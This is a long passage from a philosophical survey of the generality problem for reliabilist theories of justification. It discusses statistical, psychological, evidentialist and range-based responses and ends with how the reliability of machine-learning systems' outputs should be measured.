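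Kampa accepts the collapse proof but thinks a different restriction saves the statistical approach. He proposes that a factor may divide a type only if the resulting part has a narrower problem, algorithm or architecture than the whole. He imagines a type with five tokens that all solve the same problem in the same way on the same kind of system. Three produce true beliefs and two produce false ones. Beebe's rule splits the tokens by truth, but Kampa's keeps them together, so none of the five beliefs is perfectly justified or perfectly unjustified. Dates and times can't divide a type either, because they make no difference to its problem, algorithm or architecture.

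The restriction seems to remove the effect of light as well. Smith apparently solves the same problem with the same algorithm in daylight and at dusk, so all 100 identifications would form a single type with a rate of 81%. Two referees raised this kind of objection, and Kampa answers that the inputs a process receives help to define the problem it solves. If Smith sees a duck on a sunny day and Jones sees one in fog, they receive different visual inputs, even though both conclude there is a duck in the pond. The inputs received in good conditions are a subset of those received in all conditions, so seeing in good conditions counts as a narrower problem.

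Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that Kampa's version is no better off than Beebe's. He thinks that, depending on the interpretation, it either sorts processes far too narrowly or fails to clarify what reliabilism implies about justification.

Kampa's use of inputs shows how hard it is to avoid sorting too narrowly. Suppose that Smith's three daylight errors were all about plane trees, whose leaves look much like maple leaves. The daylight images without plane trees are a smaller set of inputs, so by Kampa's reasoning, identifying trees from them is a narrower problem, and Smith solves it perfectly. One can separate true beliefs from false ones this way whenever they come from different inputs, and much of the collapse returns.

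Kampa suggests that inputs do not need to be finer than the concepts a person applies to what she senses. On this view, someone who cannot tell mauve from purple receives the input "purple" from a mauve wall. That would prevent many of the unwanted divisions, because Smith presumably applies the concept of a maple to the plane trees too. But Smith and Jones both apply the concept of a duck, in sun and in fog. If inputs are that coarse, they receive the same input, and Kampa's answer to the referees fails.

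Wunderlich proposed in 2003 that the justification of a belief depends on a list of reliabilities, one for each type to which the token belongs, rather than on the reliability of a single type. For Smith at dusk, the list would include 81% for all her identifications and 60% for those at dusk. Anyone who still wants to say whether her belief is justified has to decide how much each figure counts.

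### Common sense and context

Ordinary speakers seem to classify processes without statistics. They would say that Smith saw a maple, and would never think of grouping her true beliefs together as a kind of process. Goldman's early examples, such as wishful thinking and remembering, came from everyday speech. Conee and Feldman object that everyday speech provides too many types, since "a visual process", "a daytime process", "an indoor process" and "an identification of a tree" all describe what Smith did.

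They also don't think it would help to sort beliefs by the habit that produced them. Smith may concentrate, recall which trees grow in the area and count the points on a leaf, all from habit on one occasion. She may use no habit at all when she happens to notice a cardinal in the maple, yet she is justified in believing it is there. A single habit can also produce both justified and unjustified beliefs. Someone who habitually judges the theme of a philosophy article from its last paragraph is justified only when that paragraph states the theme clearly.

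Sorting processes by how general their resulting beliefs are works no better. "This is a giraffe" and "this is a crocodile" are equally general, but ordinary observers easily mistake crocodiles for alligators and rarely mistake giraffes for other animals. Conee and Feldman add that even a long description, such as the visual classification by species of a close, unobstructed object in bright sunlight, covers people who know the species and people who don't, whether sober or drunk.

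Mark Heller argued in 1995 that it is unreasonable to demand a general principle for choosing the type, because people understand one another when they apply the ordinary word "reliable" to things that belong to many types. He concluded that the context of the judgement determines the type. Conee and Feldman agree that context affects how reliable something must be to be called "reliable", since that depends partly on how important it is to rely on it. They also describe a case in which context does determine the type. Jones has three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill and shifting into gear, jump-starting it, and praying before turning the key. He says that only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means.

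Most judgements about knowledge have no such background. When Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, nobody has listed any types of process. Jones may be thinking of the perception of familiar objects, of the perception of well-lit trees, or of no process at all, and this doesn't seem to affect whether his claim is true.

A speaker can also have the wrong process in mind. Jones watches Smith name a bird after the briefest glimpse in poor light, and he says that she doesn't know what it is. In fact, Smith recognized the bird by its song, a possibility that never occurred to Jones. A contextualist could require that the speaker have in mind a type to which the token really belongs. But then Jones has picked out no type, and the theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is knowledge, even though it clearly is.

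### The categories people find natural

Heller's critics assumed that ordinary contexts do not single out a type, but whether they do is partly a question for psychology. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats reliabilism as what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a more exact replacement for an everyday concept that should apply in most of the same cases. Olsson takes Conee and Feldman's strongest objection to be that reliabilism fails this test. People agree that a woman looking at a tree in broad daylight is justified in believing it is there, but supposedly would not agree on whether the process that formed her belief was reliable, because nobody has told them how to classify it.

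In his later paper, Olsson sketches an experiment to find out. Two groups would watch some twenty short films in which a person comes to believe something. One group would judge whether each belief is justified, and the other whether the person acquired it reliably. On Olsson's reading, Conee and Feldman must expect the reliability group to disagree widely. He expects people to agree both within each group and between the two, because most people would think of the woman as simply seeing a tree.

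He bases this on research into how people classify things. People who see a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair rather than a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. Psychologists call this middle level the basic level. People recognize objects faster at this level, children use its names earlier, and the names tend to be shorter. The usual explanation is that the basic level is a compromise between having few categories and having informative ones. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues proposed in 1976 that it is the broadest level at which people can list a cluster of shared attributes. Their participants listed no shared attributes for furniture, several for chairs, such as legs, a seat and a back, and no additional ones for kitchen chairs.

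Olsson extends the rule to forming beliefs. He supposes that people associate nothing in particular with perceiving, but associate seeing with reliability for most practical purposes. "Seeing" would then be the basic level, and people would judge the woman's process reliable. If someone instead asks for the very high reliability that a court or a scientist needs, the rule selects "seeing clearly", because, he supposes, people associate such reliability only with that narrower category. These associations are his hypotheses, not experimental results.

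Goldman objected with a case in which the verdict changes each time the description becomes more specific. John believes that the person over there is Susan because he sees her, and seeing is reliable. But something partly blocks his view, and seeing a partly hidden object is unreliable. The obstacle hides only her body, however, and seeing a person whose face is visible is reliable. Rosch's rule classifies the process as "seeing", which gives the right verdict here, but it would classify it the same way if the obstacle hid Susan's face, when that verdict would be wrong.

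Olsson therefore amends the rule. One first finds the most specific available category to which the process belongs and notes whether people associate that category with reliability. One then chooses the broadest category with the same verdict. The type is seeing if only Susan's body is hidden, and seeing a partly hidden object if her face is hidden. Both are everyday categories, and both verdicts are correct.

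But on the amended rule, the most specific category always decides whether the process is reliable, and the broader category that the rule then selects is only a shorter label for the same verdict. The verdict therefore depends on which specific categories are available, and Olsson says that people may add them during a conversation until they stop. If Mary never asks John about the obstacle, the narrowest category might be "seeing", and his belief would count as reliably formed even if he could not see Susan's face.

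### Whether agreement identifies the right type

Martin Jönsson, a colleague of Olsson's, tested whether people agree, and reports three experiments in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). Two were free-naming studies, in which participants choose their own words, and they supported the existence of a basic level among names for belief-forming processes. In the third, people's judgements of the basic-level processes' reliability correlated very strongly with their judgements of justification and knowledge. According to Olsson, agreement about the type reached 100% for some of the scenarios, and Jönsson made sure that the order of presentation could not affect the results. The scenarios came from everyday life, so the results may not extend to the odder cases that philosophers discuss.

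These results count against the claim that people cannot classify a process unless someone first suggests how, but they give less support to Olsson's explanation. Jönsson's *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes* found that people converge on these verbs much as they converge on "chair", although the verbs do not form a neat hierarchy. Rosch's rule looks for the broadest level with shared attributes, so it needs a hierarchy. Jönsson concludes that his findings only partly validate Olsson's proposal and cast doubt on the whole strategy of explaining the basic level this way.

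A reliabilist would predict the correlation between reliability and justification, but it would also appear if people used "reliable" as a loose term of approval for beliefs they already considered justified. Their judgements of reliability would then depend on their judgements of justification, the reverse of what reliabilism requires.

Even complete agreement would not show that people had chosen the right type. Everyone who watched Smith glimpse the bird might agree that she identified it by a brief look in poor light, and all be wrong. Olsson concedes that his account describes how people classify processes and gives no method for finding the correct type, though he hopes someone could develop one from it. He thinks this description is enough to answer Conee and Feldman, but it answers only the objection he attributes to them. They also asked for types whose reliability matches how well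 justified the beliefs are, and Olsson relies for this on the correlation Jönsson found between people's judgements.

A shared category can be accurate but unsuitable. Carnap gives the concept of a fish as one example of successful explication. The everyday concept had covered whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower one about which they could state more general truths. "Seeing a tree" may need similar treatment. Observers could agree that all 100 of Smith's identifications were cases of seeing a tree, and the success rate for that type would be 81%. Someone who relied on that figure at dusk would be wrong 40% of the time, about twice as often as she expected.

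## Whether rival theories of justification face the same problem

Relying on the 81% figure at dusk is a mistake on any theory of justification. Even someone who has never heard of reliabilism needs to know which track record applies to the belief she is assessing. Some reliabilists conclude that other theories of justification must also answer the typing question, so its difficulty is no reason to prefer a rival. In *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, Tolly (2017) calls this a parrying response and defends Juan Comesaña's and Michael Bishop's versions of it.

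The obvious rival is evidentialism, which Conee and Feldman defend. On this view, a belief is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. Evidence consists of mental states such as experiences and other justified beliefs. Conee and Feldman do not explain fit in terms of anything else. They define justification without reference to processes or frequencies, so the typing question does not seem to arise.

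### Comesaña's appeal to what a belief is based on

Comesaña's argument, first published in 2006, starts from the fact that a belief can fit a person's evidence without being well-founded. Suppose Smith sees the maple plainly but believes it is there only because a fortune-teller said so. The belief fits her evidence, yet she holds it for a bad reason. The evidentialists Conee and Feldman therefore add that, for a belief to be well-founded, the person must base it on evidence that it fits and must not have a more inclusive body of evidence that it fails to fit. Comesaña's *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* illustrates the last requirement with someone who believes that Fred is over nine because Fred has gray hair. If the believer also knows that Fred has a condition that can turn hair gray early, the hair alone is no longer enough.

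The argument then has three premises. Every adequate theory must distinguish beliefs held for good reasons from beliefs held for bad ones, so every theory needs the idea of basing a belief on evidence. If every theory needs this idea, reliabilists may use it as well. And once they use it, each belief has a definite process type, namely believing that p on the basis of evidence E. Comesaña's well-founded reliabilism says that a belief is justified if and only if:

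- the person has evidence E and bases the belief that p on it;
- believing that p on the basis of E is a reliable type;
- she has no more inclusive evidence E′ such that believing that p on the basis of E′ is an unreliable type.

If the evidence includes other beliefs, these must be justified too, as Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, specifies.

Smith's relevant type is then believing that there is a maple near the house on the basis of that particular visual experience. The window and the day of the week are not part of the type, because she did not base her belief on them. The rule also adds to evidentialism. Evidentialists explain what evidence is but not what makes it good, and Comesaña uses reliability to explain what makes it good.

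But these types include the content of the belief, so they share a defect with the narrowest causal types. Suppose a man concludes from the pattern in his tea leaves that maples lose their leaves in autumn. Maples do this in all the situations people typically encounter, so his belief counts as justified, and if justification increases with reliability, no belief could be better justified.

Comesaña could include more remote possibilities, among them some in which maples are evergreen. He would then have to say which possibilities count, and he admits that this task resembles the generality problem.

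Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, objects with a case in which the content does vary. Henry knows he is driving through an area full of barn facades, but he doesn't know that the facades are always green and the real barns always red. He sees a red barn and believes that there is a red barn in the field. Believing this on the basis of a red-barn experience is reliable, but Henry ignores a danger he knows about, and he would have been just as confident about a green facade. To avoid calling him justified, Comesaña would have to describe the evidence more broadly, for instance as an experience of something barn-like, and choosing how broadly to describe it raises the typing question again.

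Wallbridge's own remedy is to divide a belief into parts. For example, you see £200 on the kitchen table, Tina says she is buying something from a friend, her friend Sam arrives with an oddly shaped box, and later you hear an electric guitar. You conclude that Tina bought a guitar from Sam for £200. The money supports only your belief about the price, and the sound supports only your belief about what she bought. Wallbridge requires every such response to a reason to be reliable. This explains why Henry's belief is defective, since his response to the barn-like look is unreliable there, whatever the colour. But each response still needs a type. Smith's response to the look of the tree could be a response to this exact outline, to pointed lobes, or to leaves in general.

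Comesaña later found a different fault in theories of this kind. Suppose that a certain proportion of leaves with a particular shape come from oaks. Someone who knows nothing about oaks sees such a leaf, and her confidence that it is an oak leaf happens to equal that proportion. Her confidence matches the objective probability and she bases it on the shape, but it is not justified. Comesaña rejects the reply that she cannot base her confidence on the shape unless she appreciates the connection between that shape and oaks, because her appreciation would itself have to be justified, which starts a regress.

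He now measures reliability by evidential probability, meaning how strongly the evidence supports the proposition, regardless of the actual frequencies. This removes the counterexample, but evidential probability already encodes which attitudes are justified. He accepts that the resulting theory gives up Goldman's original aim of explaining justification in terms that do not presuppose it.

Evidentialists do need an account of basing, but this reply to them achieves less than it first seems to. Once they know what Smith's evidence is, they ask whether her belief fits it, without counting how often beliefs of some type are true. However, they leave "fit" unexplained, and they also have to say which of Smith's many memories count as evidence she has at a given moment. If they count the memories she is disposed to recall, they need an account of that disposition, which can be described more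 or less broadly.

### Bishop's argument from known track records

Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, looks instead at people who use reliability as a reason. Sandra, a doctor, must judge whether Sam, without special treatment, will die within 30 days of his heart attack. She knows that a simple decision tree makes such judgements more reliably than doctors do. The tree classes a patient as high risk if his lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or below, or if he is over 62.5 years old and has sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. Otherwise, he is low risk. Sandra applies the tree and concludes that Sam is low risk. Her belief is justified because she knows that the tree is reliable and that she used it.

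Paula appears to reason the same way. From noon to 4:55 she balances her checkbook, doing a few thousand easy sums, and for the next five minutes she forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five are true. Her record is even better than the tree's, but it doesn't justify any of her optimistic beliefs.

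An evidentialist must explain why the tree's record supports Sandra's belief but the afternoon's record does not support Paula's. Bishop argues that without a solution to the generality problem, nobody can explain this, so no theory can account for Sandra's justification. He considers four ways to avoid this conclusion.

Perhaps the relevant type is the one the person decided to use, but Paula can decide to rely on beliefs formed between noon and five. Sandra might instead need only a simple induction, that most beliefs formed with the tree are true, so this one probably is too. Bishop replies that Paula can give the same kind of induction.

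An evidentialist might also deny that the tree's record helps justify the belief, and say that Sam's age and blood pressure justify it by themselves. But Sandra may admit that she could not have judged Sam's risk from those facts without the tree. Bishop also describes a woman who is unsure about American presidents but knows that a certain person is highly reliable on the subject. If that person tells her that Lincoln was the sixteenth president, she is better justified in believing it than if a stranger had told her. Only her knowledge of the speaker's reliability explains the difference.

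The last suggestion is a basic principle on which beliefs formed by certain methods are justified, but not because the methods are reliable. Bishop objects that nobody has stated this principle, and he argues that a reliabilist could borrow it anyway. He imagines Andres, whose mind happens to follow the same decision tree as Sandra, although he knows nothing about how he reasons. Bishop says that if a principle explains why the tree is the relevant type for Sandra, it must also explain why it is for Andres.

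### What the rest of the evidence contributes

Conee (2013) disagrees, arguing in *The specificity of the generality problem* that Bishop's examples create no generality problem for some theories, and that an evidentialist view can account for the justification in those examples.

One way to distinguish Sandra's induction from Paula's is to look at everything each of them knows. Suppose Paula got 2,997 of 3,000 sums right and all ten of her predictions will turn out false. Her record for the afternoon is 99.6%, but she knows that almost all of it comes from arithmetic and that she made the predictions by a very different method. Her total evidence therefore gives her no reason to expect the predictions to come true. Sandra knows of nothing comparable that sets Sam apart from the patients on whom researchers tested the tree. The two inductions are alike only if we ignore this difference in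 background knowledge, as Bishop does when he treats them as analogous.

The same point weakens his claim that reliabilists could borrow the evidentialist's principle. A principle about a person's evidence for a method's reliability can apply to Sandra, who has such evidence, but not to Andres, who has none.

On this approach, an evidentialist needs only a verdict on what the person's evidence supports, and this may be vague. She does not need a unique relevant type for every belief. But people who validate methods, who reason just as Sandra does, need something more definite. Suppose a hospital finds that the tree is right for 90% of all patients, 70% of diabetics and 95% of patients under fifty. Sam is a 45-year-old diabetic, and nobody has measured the tree's accuracy for diabetics under fifty. Telling Sandra to believe what her evidence supports does not help her, because she is trying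 to find out whether it supports 70%, 95% or some other figure.

This is the reference class problem, and evidentialism does not remove it. Conee may well be right that it poses no threat to a theory of justification, since Sandra can be justified in remaining unsure, but she still has to decide how to treat Sam. To do better, she would have to learn why the tree does worse with diabetics and whether that reason applies to young ones. Her problem differs from the reliabilist's in that the record she should use depends on her information. A colleague who knew only the overall figure of 90% could reasonably rely on it.

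Tolly replies to critics of Bishop and Comesaña and thinks parrying responses are far stronger than defenders of the generality problem have realized. His dissertation, *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* (2016), argues that if reliabilists have a special burden to explain which types are relevant, so do defenders of almost every competing theory. If he is right, philosophers lose a reason to prefer those competitors, but there is still no verdict on Smith's belief, and Sandra still has three figures for one patient. Bishop does not claim to have solved the problem. He says that we should either stop being pessimistic about finding a solution or give up trying to develop theories of justification.

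### Methods, competences and design plans

Many theories of knowledge assess something very like a process. Wallbridge argues that the currently popular ones all require a reliable process, whether the term they use is "method", "capacity" or "ability". The well-known accounts by Robert Nozick, Ernest Sosa and Alvin Plantinga differ in how much they add to the idea of a process.

Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge tracks the truth. On his account, Smith knows by a method M that there is a maple near the house if there is one, she believes this by M, and two further conditions hold. If there were no maple and she used M to find out, she would not believe that there was one. If there were a maple and she used M, she would believe it. Nozick included methods to handle cases like that of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, relatives would have kept him away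 and told her he was fine. She would still have believed he was well, but by a different method, so this possibility does not prevent her from knowing it by sight.

Nozick counted methods as the same if they are the same from the inside, and he treated the experience on which a belief rests as part of the method. On a strict reading, Smith's method then includes the particular maple-like experience she has. To test the first condition, we imagine that there is no maple but she has the same experience anyway, perhaps because of an excellent artificial tree. She would still believe that a maple is there, so she does not know it. If her method is instead looking at whatever is outside and judging by the leaves, we can imagine an oak or an empty lawn. She would not believe that a maple is there, so she does know it. "Method" is therefore another name for the process type, and the choice of type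 reverses the verdict on an ordinary case of knowledge.

Sosa compares believing to archery. A good shot hits the target because of the archer's skill, and a belief amounts to knowledge, at least of a basic sort, when it is true because of the believer's competence. A competence is a person's disposition to succeed in suitable conditions. In its full form, it includes her skill, her condition (such as being awake and sober), and her situation (such as having enough light). Smith is alert, the light is good, and she is right because she can recognize maples, so she knows.

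This does not settle how general the competence is. Smith can recognize maples, recognize common trees and see, and each of these abilities helps to explain why she is right. Conee and Feldman's elm numerologist raises the same difficulty, because his magic number never misleads him about elms. Sosa can deny that the numerologist has a competence only by requiring success with other trees as well. In 1991, Sosa suggested describing competences in terms a community can usefully generalize about when it keeps track of whom to depend on. His proposal makes the answer to the typing question depend on what the community finds useful.

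Plantinga, who had pressed the generality problem against Goldman, offered his own account of warrant in 1993. Warrant is his term for what turns true belief into knowledge. A belief has enough warrant for knowledge only if the person's faculties produce it while working properly, in an environment like the one they were designed for, and according to a part of their design plan that aims at truth. Beliefs formed in this way must also be very likely to be true. The design plan specifies how the faculties should respond in various circumstances, and under this definition either God or evolution could be responsible for it.

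On Plantinga's theory, Smith's maple belief has warrant because her eyes and memory work properly, a sunny garden is a normal environment, and the part of her design plan that governs recognizing things aims at truth. Plantinga comes closer than Nozick or Sosa to replacing the typing question, because he treats what Smith's faculties are supposed to do as a fact about her that does not depend on how anyone describes the event. But he also requires that beliefs produced under the relevant part of the plan be likely to be true, and several parts are involved. Smith learned about maples, so presumably no part concerns maples in particular. The relevant part might govern recognizing objects, learning to classify plants or trusting teachers, and these could differ in how often they lead to true beliefs.

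A manufactured instrument is an easier case, because someone wrote down its design plan. If the maker of the cook's thermometer states in the leaflet that it is meant for food between 0 and 100 degrees, the cook has a reason to group her reading of the chicken with other readings of food in that range. She or the maker still has to test some of them to learn how often such readings are right.

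## The range of situations over which reliability is measured

A type of process has a degree of reliability only relative to a range of situations, so a reliabilist who has identified the relevant type still has to say which range counts. Suppose the relevant type for the cook's reading is readings by this model of thermometer. In home kitchens 97% of them may be right to within a degree, while in a pottery kiln none would be. The maker sets a range by giving limits of 0 and 100 degrees. Smith's way of recognizing maples may likewise work well on a street without plane trees and badly on one full of them, although she uses the same process on both.

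### Typical situations

Alston measured reliability only over the situations we typically encounter. Conee and Feldman followed him but had doubts about who "we" are and what counts as typical. Suppose a forester identifies trees from a helicopter. If "we" means people in general, her judgements from the air are justified only if the same process is reliable on the ground, where most people see trees. If "we" means foresters who fly, the range suits her work better, but someone has to pick that group from the many she belongs to, which is the reference class problem again.

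"Typically" also doesn't specify how much weight each situation gets. Smith was right about 95% of trees in daylight and 60% at dusk. If daylight and dusk count equally, her overall rate is 77.5%. If daylight counts ten times as much because it lasts ten times as long, her overall rate is about 92%.

Philosophers have mostly argued about a different part of the range question, namely which possible worlds to count. If a demon gave someone exactly the experiences of a normal life, nearly all her perceptual beliefs would be false. Many philosophers think she would still be justified, but a reliabilist who measures reliability in her own world must deny it. In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring it in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Even after choosing a world, a reliabilist must decide which situations within it to include.

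Lyons keeps these matters out of his theory of types, so he can say that the same process works in one place and fails in another. If the type included the plane trees, Smith would switch to a new process when she turned a corner, even if she kept thinking in the same way.

David Henderson and Terence Horgan argued in 2006 that a process must be reliable across many possible worlds to justify a belief. They imagined two people, Athena and Fortuna, in an area full of barn facades where all the yellow buildings happen to be real barns. Athena has long experience of barns but mistakes many of the facades for them. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn. Although Fortuna is nearly always right in this area and Athena is often wrong, Henderson and Horgan judged that only Athena is justified.

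Peter Graham replied that perception often fails this test. Some birds recognize mates by beak colour alone, which works in their habitat but would fail in many others. In his view, Fortuna's beliefs are unjustified because her process is reliable only by luck. He would measure reliability over normal circumstances, meaning those in which a process acquired its function of producing true beliefs, whether by natural selection or by learning.

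### How far back a process reaches

The situations that matter also depend on where the process starts. Weatherson (2012) points out in *The Temporal Generality Problem* that a belief can be the end of several processes of different lengths. He compares this to travelling from Michigan to see a friend in New York, where his last step completes a walk from the subway, a trip from the airport and the whole journey. If he finds his way easily around Manhattan but often misses planes, the walk is a reliable process and the whole journey is not. It makes no sense to ask whether his arrival, considered by itself, came from a reliable process. So even if every token process had exactly one relevant type, a reliabilist would still have to say which token process produced the belief.

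Sometimes a better description of the last step removes the difficulty. Someone hears an astrologer say that Napoleon will win the 2013 US presidential election, believes it, and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. Deducing obvious consequences is usually reliable, but Weatherson says that this person is deducing consequences from a belief formed by an unreliable process, which is not reliable. The same redescription would count against the child who guessed that 7 × 8 is 56 and has recalled it ever since.

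Weatherson thinks this remedy fails in at least one case. Someone reads a highly reliable device without knowing that it is reliable. She believes what it displays and concludes that it was accurate this time. Reading the display, trusting the device and drawing the obvious conclusion all seem reliable. Yet together they amount to checking a device by trusting it, which Hilary Kornblith classifies as an unreliable process. If the last step is reliable and the whole process is not, the theory implies that her conclusion is both justified and unjustified. To call the last step unreliable, a reliabilist would have to restrict what people can learn by deduction from reliably formed beliefs, and Weatherson doubts that anyone can do this without being arbitrary.

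Whether the whole sequence is unreliable depends on the range of situations we count. With this device, it nearly always leads to a true conclusion. It is unreliable only if we also count its use on faulty devices, which the person would approve just as readily.

### A system that is accurate only locally

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman uses examples of AI systems to argue that reliabilists should measure reliability over a much smaller range of situations than they usually do. In his main case, a system classifies a photograph as containing a dog. The user sees this output but not the photograph. She knows little about the system except that it passed a test, in which it was right more than 90% of the time on images its developers had kept out of its training.

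Such a system would be wrong far more often over all possible inputs. Most ways of filling a grid with coloured pixels produce meaningless static, and a system without a "don't know" option has to label all of it. Realistic images cause errors too. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues showed a vision model pictures of vehicles in many positions. It recognized them in their usual positions but mislabelled 97% of the possible poses, and it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow. Accuracy can also change over time. Programs that forecast product demand worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and masks. A newer model may recognize an overturned bus, but any system that must always give an answer will still mislabel static.

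Buijsman thinks that people can clearly get justified beliefs from systems like this. If the process is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs, reliabilists should therefore measure its reliability over only some of them.

Buijsman answers the objection that his type is too broad by arguing that the leading theories of types do not allow a narrower one. An example of a narrower type is believing the system about ordinary photographs taken from the usual angle, which may be reliable throughout. On Comesaña's theory, the user bases her belief on the same evidence whatever the input, namely the system's output that there is a dog. On Olsson's and Jönsson's, the type is the one people would naturally name, and they would probably say that she believed the computer. On Lyons's, the angle of the bus is not a parameter because it does not affect how she processes the output. Beebe's rule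 divides the inputs, but it keeps dividing them until only true or only false beliefs remain.

Buijsman's use of Lyons is open to question. He includes the system's computation in the process when he says that the algorithm is always the same, but he looks for parameters only in the user's mind. In Smith's case, low contrast changes the process type even though her visual algorithm stays the same. If the computer's processing is also part of the process, the contrast or angle of the image might be a parameter of that processing. Lyons could then use a narrower type to explain some of the errors, but not those that occur when the world changes and the processing does not.

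Buijsman's own proposal restricts the range in two ways. The cases must have similar content. If the system says there is a dog, for example, the range covers only cases where it says so or should have said so. The inputs must also differ from the actual one only by small, plausible changes. He adds that the system's reliability over this range must not be accidental, which training can ensure.

Suppose a town uses a system to identify its trees from photographs. The developers trained it on photographs taken in summer, and a clerk sees only the names it produces. In July it identifies a tree as a maple. The figures below are invented, and assume that someone checked the system on 4,000 photographs, half from summer and half from winter.

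| Photographs counted | Right | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,400 of 4,000 | 60% |
| Summer | 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% |
| Summer, where the tree is a maple or the system says it is | 200 of 250 | 80% |
| Winter, where the tree is a maple or the system says it is | 60 of 300 | 20% |

If summer photographs are similar to one another and unlike winter ones, the clerk's belief in July gets a rate of 80%. A report of a maple in January would get 20%, although the clerk forms both beliefs in the same way. Restricting the content also lets Buijsman reach different verdicts on the birdwatcher's beliefs about different species, which Lyons could not do.

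The 80% figure counts missed maples, an error the clerk can rule out because the system has reported a maple. The 250 cases consist of 200 correct reports of a maple, 20 false ones and 30 maples that the system called something else. Buijsman includes those 30 because he wants to know how well the system detects maples. For someone deciding whether to believe the report, the more useful figure is the share of maple reports that were correct, which is 200 out of 220, or 91%.

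### Deciding which inputs are similar

The example simply assumed that summer photographs resemble one another. To measure similarity, Buijsman points to distance measures from computer science. One of them is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ and x′ₖ are the values of variable k for the two inputs, and MADₖ is the median distance of that variable's values from their median. Suppose two loan applicants differ by £6,000 in income and five years in age. If the median deviations are £12,000 and ten years, each difference contributes 0.5, and the distance between the applicants is 1.

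Dividing in this way keeps income from outweighing age just because its numbers are larger. But someone still has to choose the variables and decide how far away an input may be. Suppose the town photographs a maple in October, when it has lost half its leaves. If similarity depends on leaf cover, the nearest 100 photographs show other half-bare trees, and the system might be right about 55 of them. If it depends on the pixels, sky and road fill most of the picture, so the nearest 100 may be summer photographs of the same street, and the system might be right about 85. The clerk's belief could be justified on one measure and unjustified on the other, so choosing a measure of similarity raises the same problem as choosing a type.

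The same difficulty affects Buijsman's example of programs that classify faces by gender. In a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, accuracy was about 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group with the lowest accuracy. Buijsman would assess a result for a white man mainly by results for other white men, because their faces are broadly similar. But a smiling young man may look more like a smiling young woman than like his grandfather. Sex and skin colour seem the right features for judging similarity partly because we already know that accuracy varies with them.

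Buijsman asks for a range of situations that is reasonably large but not too large, and leaves the details open. He does not want to choose the range by looking at where the process succeeds, because then someone who multiplies two numbers by adding them could count only 2 × 2, where adding gives the right answer, and the method would qualify as reliable.

He also considers using Graham's normal circumstances. For an AI system, these might be the situations in its training data, but developers can easily leave out normal cases. For example, some vision systems misread stop signs with a few pieces of tape on them. The normal circumstances might instead be the situations the designers intended, but designers can be too ambitious or too modest. The language model GPT-3, for instance, turned out to handle many tasks its makers probably did not expect.

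A reliabilist can leave the measure of similarity open, as long as there is a fact about what counts as similar, but the town has to choose one before it relies on the system in October. If it leaves the choice to the developers, they can pick a measure that makes the town's photographs look similar to the ones they tested. The town would do better to find out what makes the system go wrong, for instance by testing it on trees that have lost different amounts of foliage.

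### Which range an indicator covers

Checks like these are central to computational reliabilism. Durán (2026) defines it in *Beyond Transparency* as the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. Such a system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. People can judge its reliability by outside indicators, without understanding its inner workings. These indicators include technical performance (such as success in validation), the use of expert knowledge and accepted science, and debate among scientists about whether to accept the results.

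In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán explained reliability in terms of frequency. He now prefers Alston's idea of a tendency to succeed over an appropriate range of cases. He gives no general rule for finding this range, and his indicators do not all cover the same range.

Validation covers cases like the ones tested. For example, checking a program's forecasts of a disease against records of earlier patients with the same form of it supports forecasts for similar patients. Scientific theory can support a result for untested patients, provided the theory applies to them. Durán discusses BenevolentAI, a system that scientists used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. It drew on knowledge of how drugs affect the proteins that help the virus enter cells. Debate then narrowed the range of patients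 the recommendation covered. Other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, and the team leader agreed that patients with weakened immune systems should not receive it.

Another of his examples, IBM's Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgements. He concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. But agreement with local doctors is an imperfect measure of truth, and journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated some of its claims.

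A change in how people use a system can also take it outside the range where its reliability was measured. A network for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate because doctors gave these patients different care. If a hospital sent them home because of the rating, they would no longer receive that care, and the rating's past accuracy would be little evidence of how they would do.

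One of Durán's examples raises a problem for his theory. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs and reported that it could tell criminals from other people about 95% of the time. Durán argues that its results do not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because the network uses none of what scientists know about crime. But if it were right 95% of the time over an appropriate range of situations, it would be reliable by his definition. He suspects that it would do worse on larger and more varied sets of photographs, which would explain why its results do not justify such beliefs. If it did not do worse, he would have to accept its results or admit that scientific knowledge contributes to justification in some way other than by indicating reliability.

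### Track records and instruments

The best-known objection to relying on reliability alone in machine learning is mainly moral. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a reliable model can justify a belief even if nobody can explain its output. They ask users to limit the domains in which they treat a model as reliable, and to keep checking whether the population has changed. But when a risk score helps to keep someone in prison, they think he must be able to contest it and somebody must be accountable for it. The score comes from re-arrest rates in a large group, and he cannot tell the model about circumstances that might lower his risk. They therefore want institutions to provide human procedures for challenging such models, which leaves reliabilism intact as a theory of justified belief. These procedures could also address the question of range,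 since a prisoner might argue that he is unlike the people on whom the developers tested the model.

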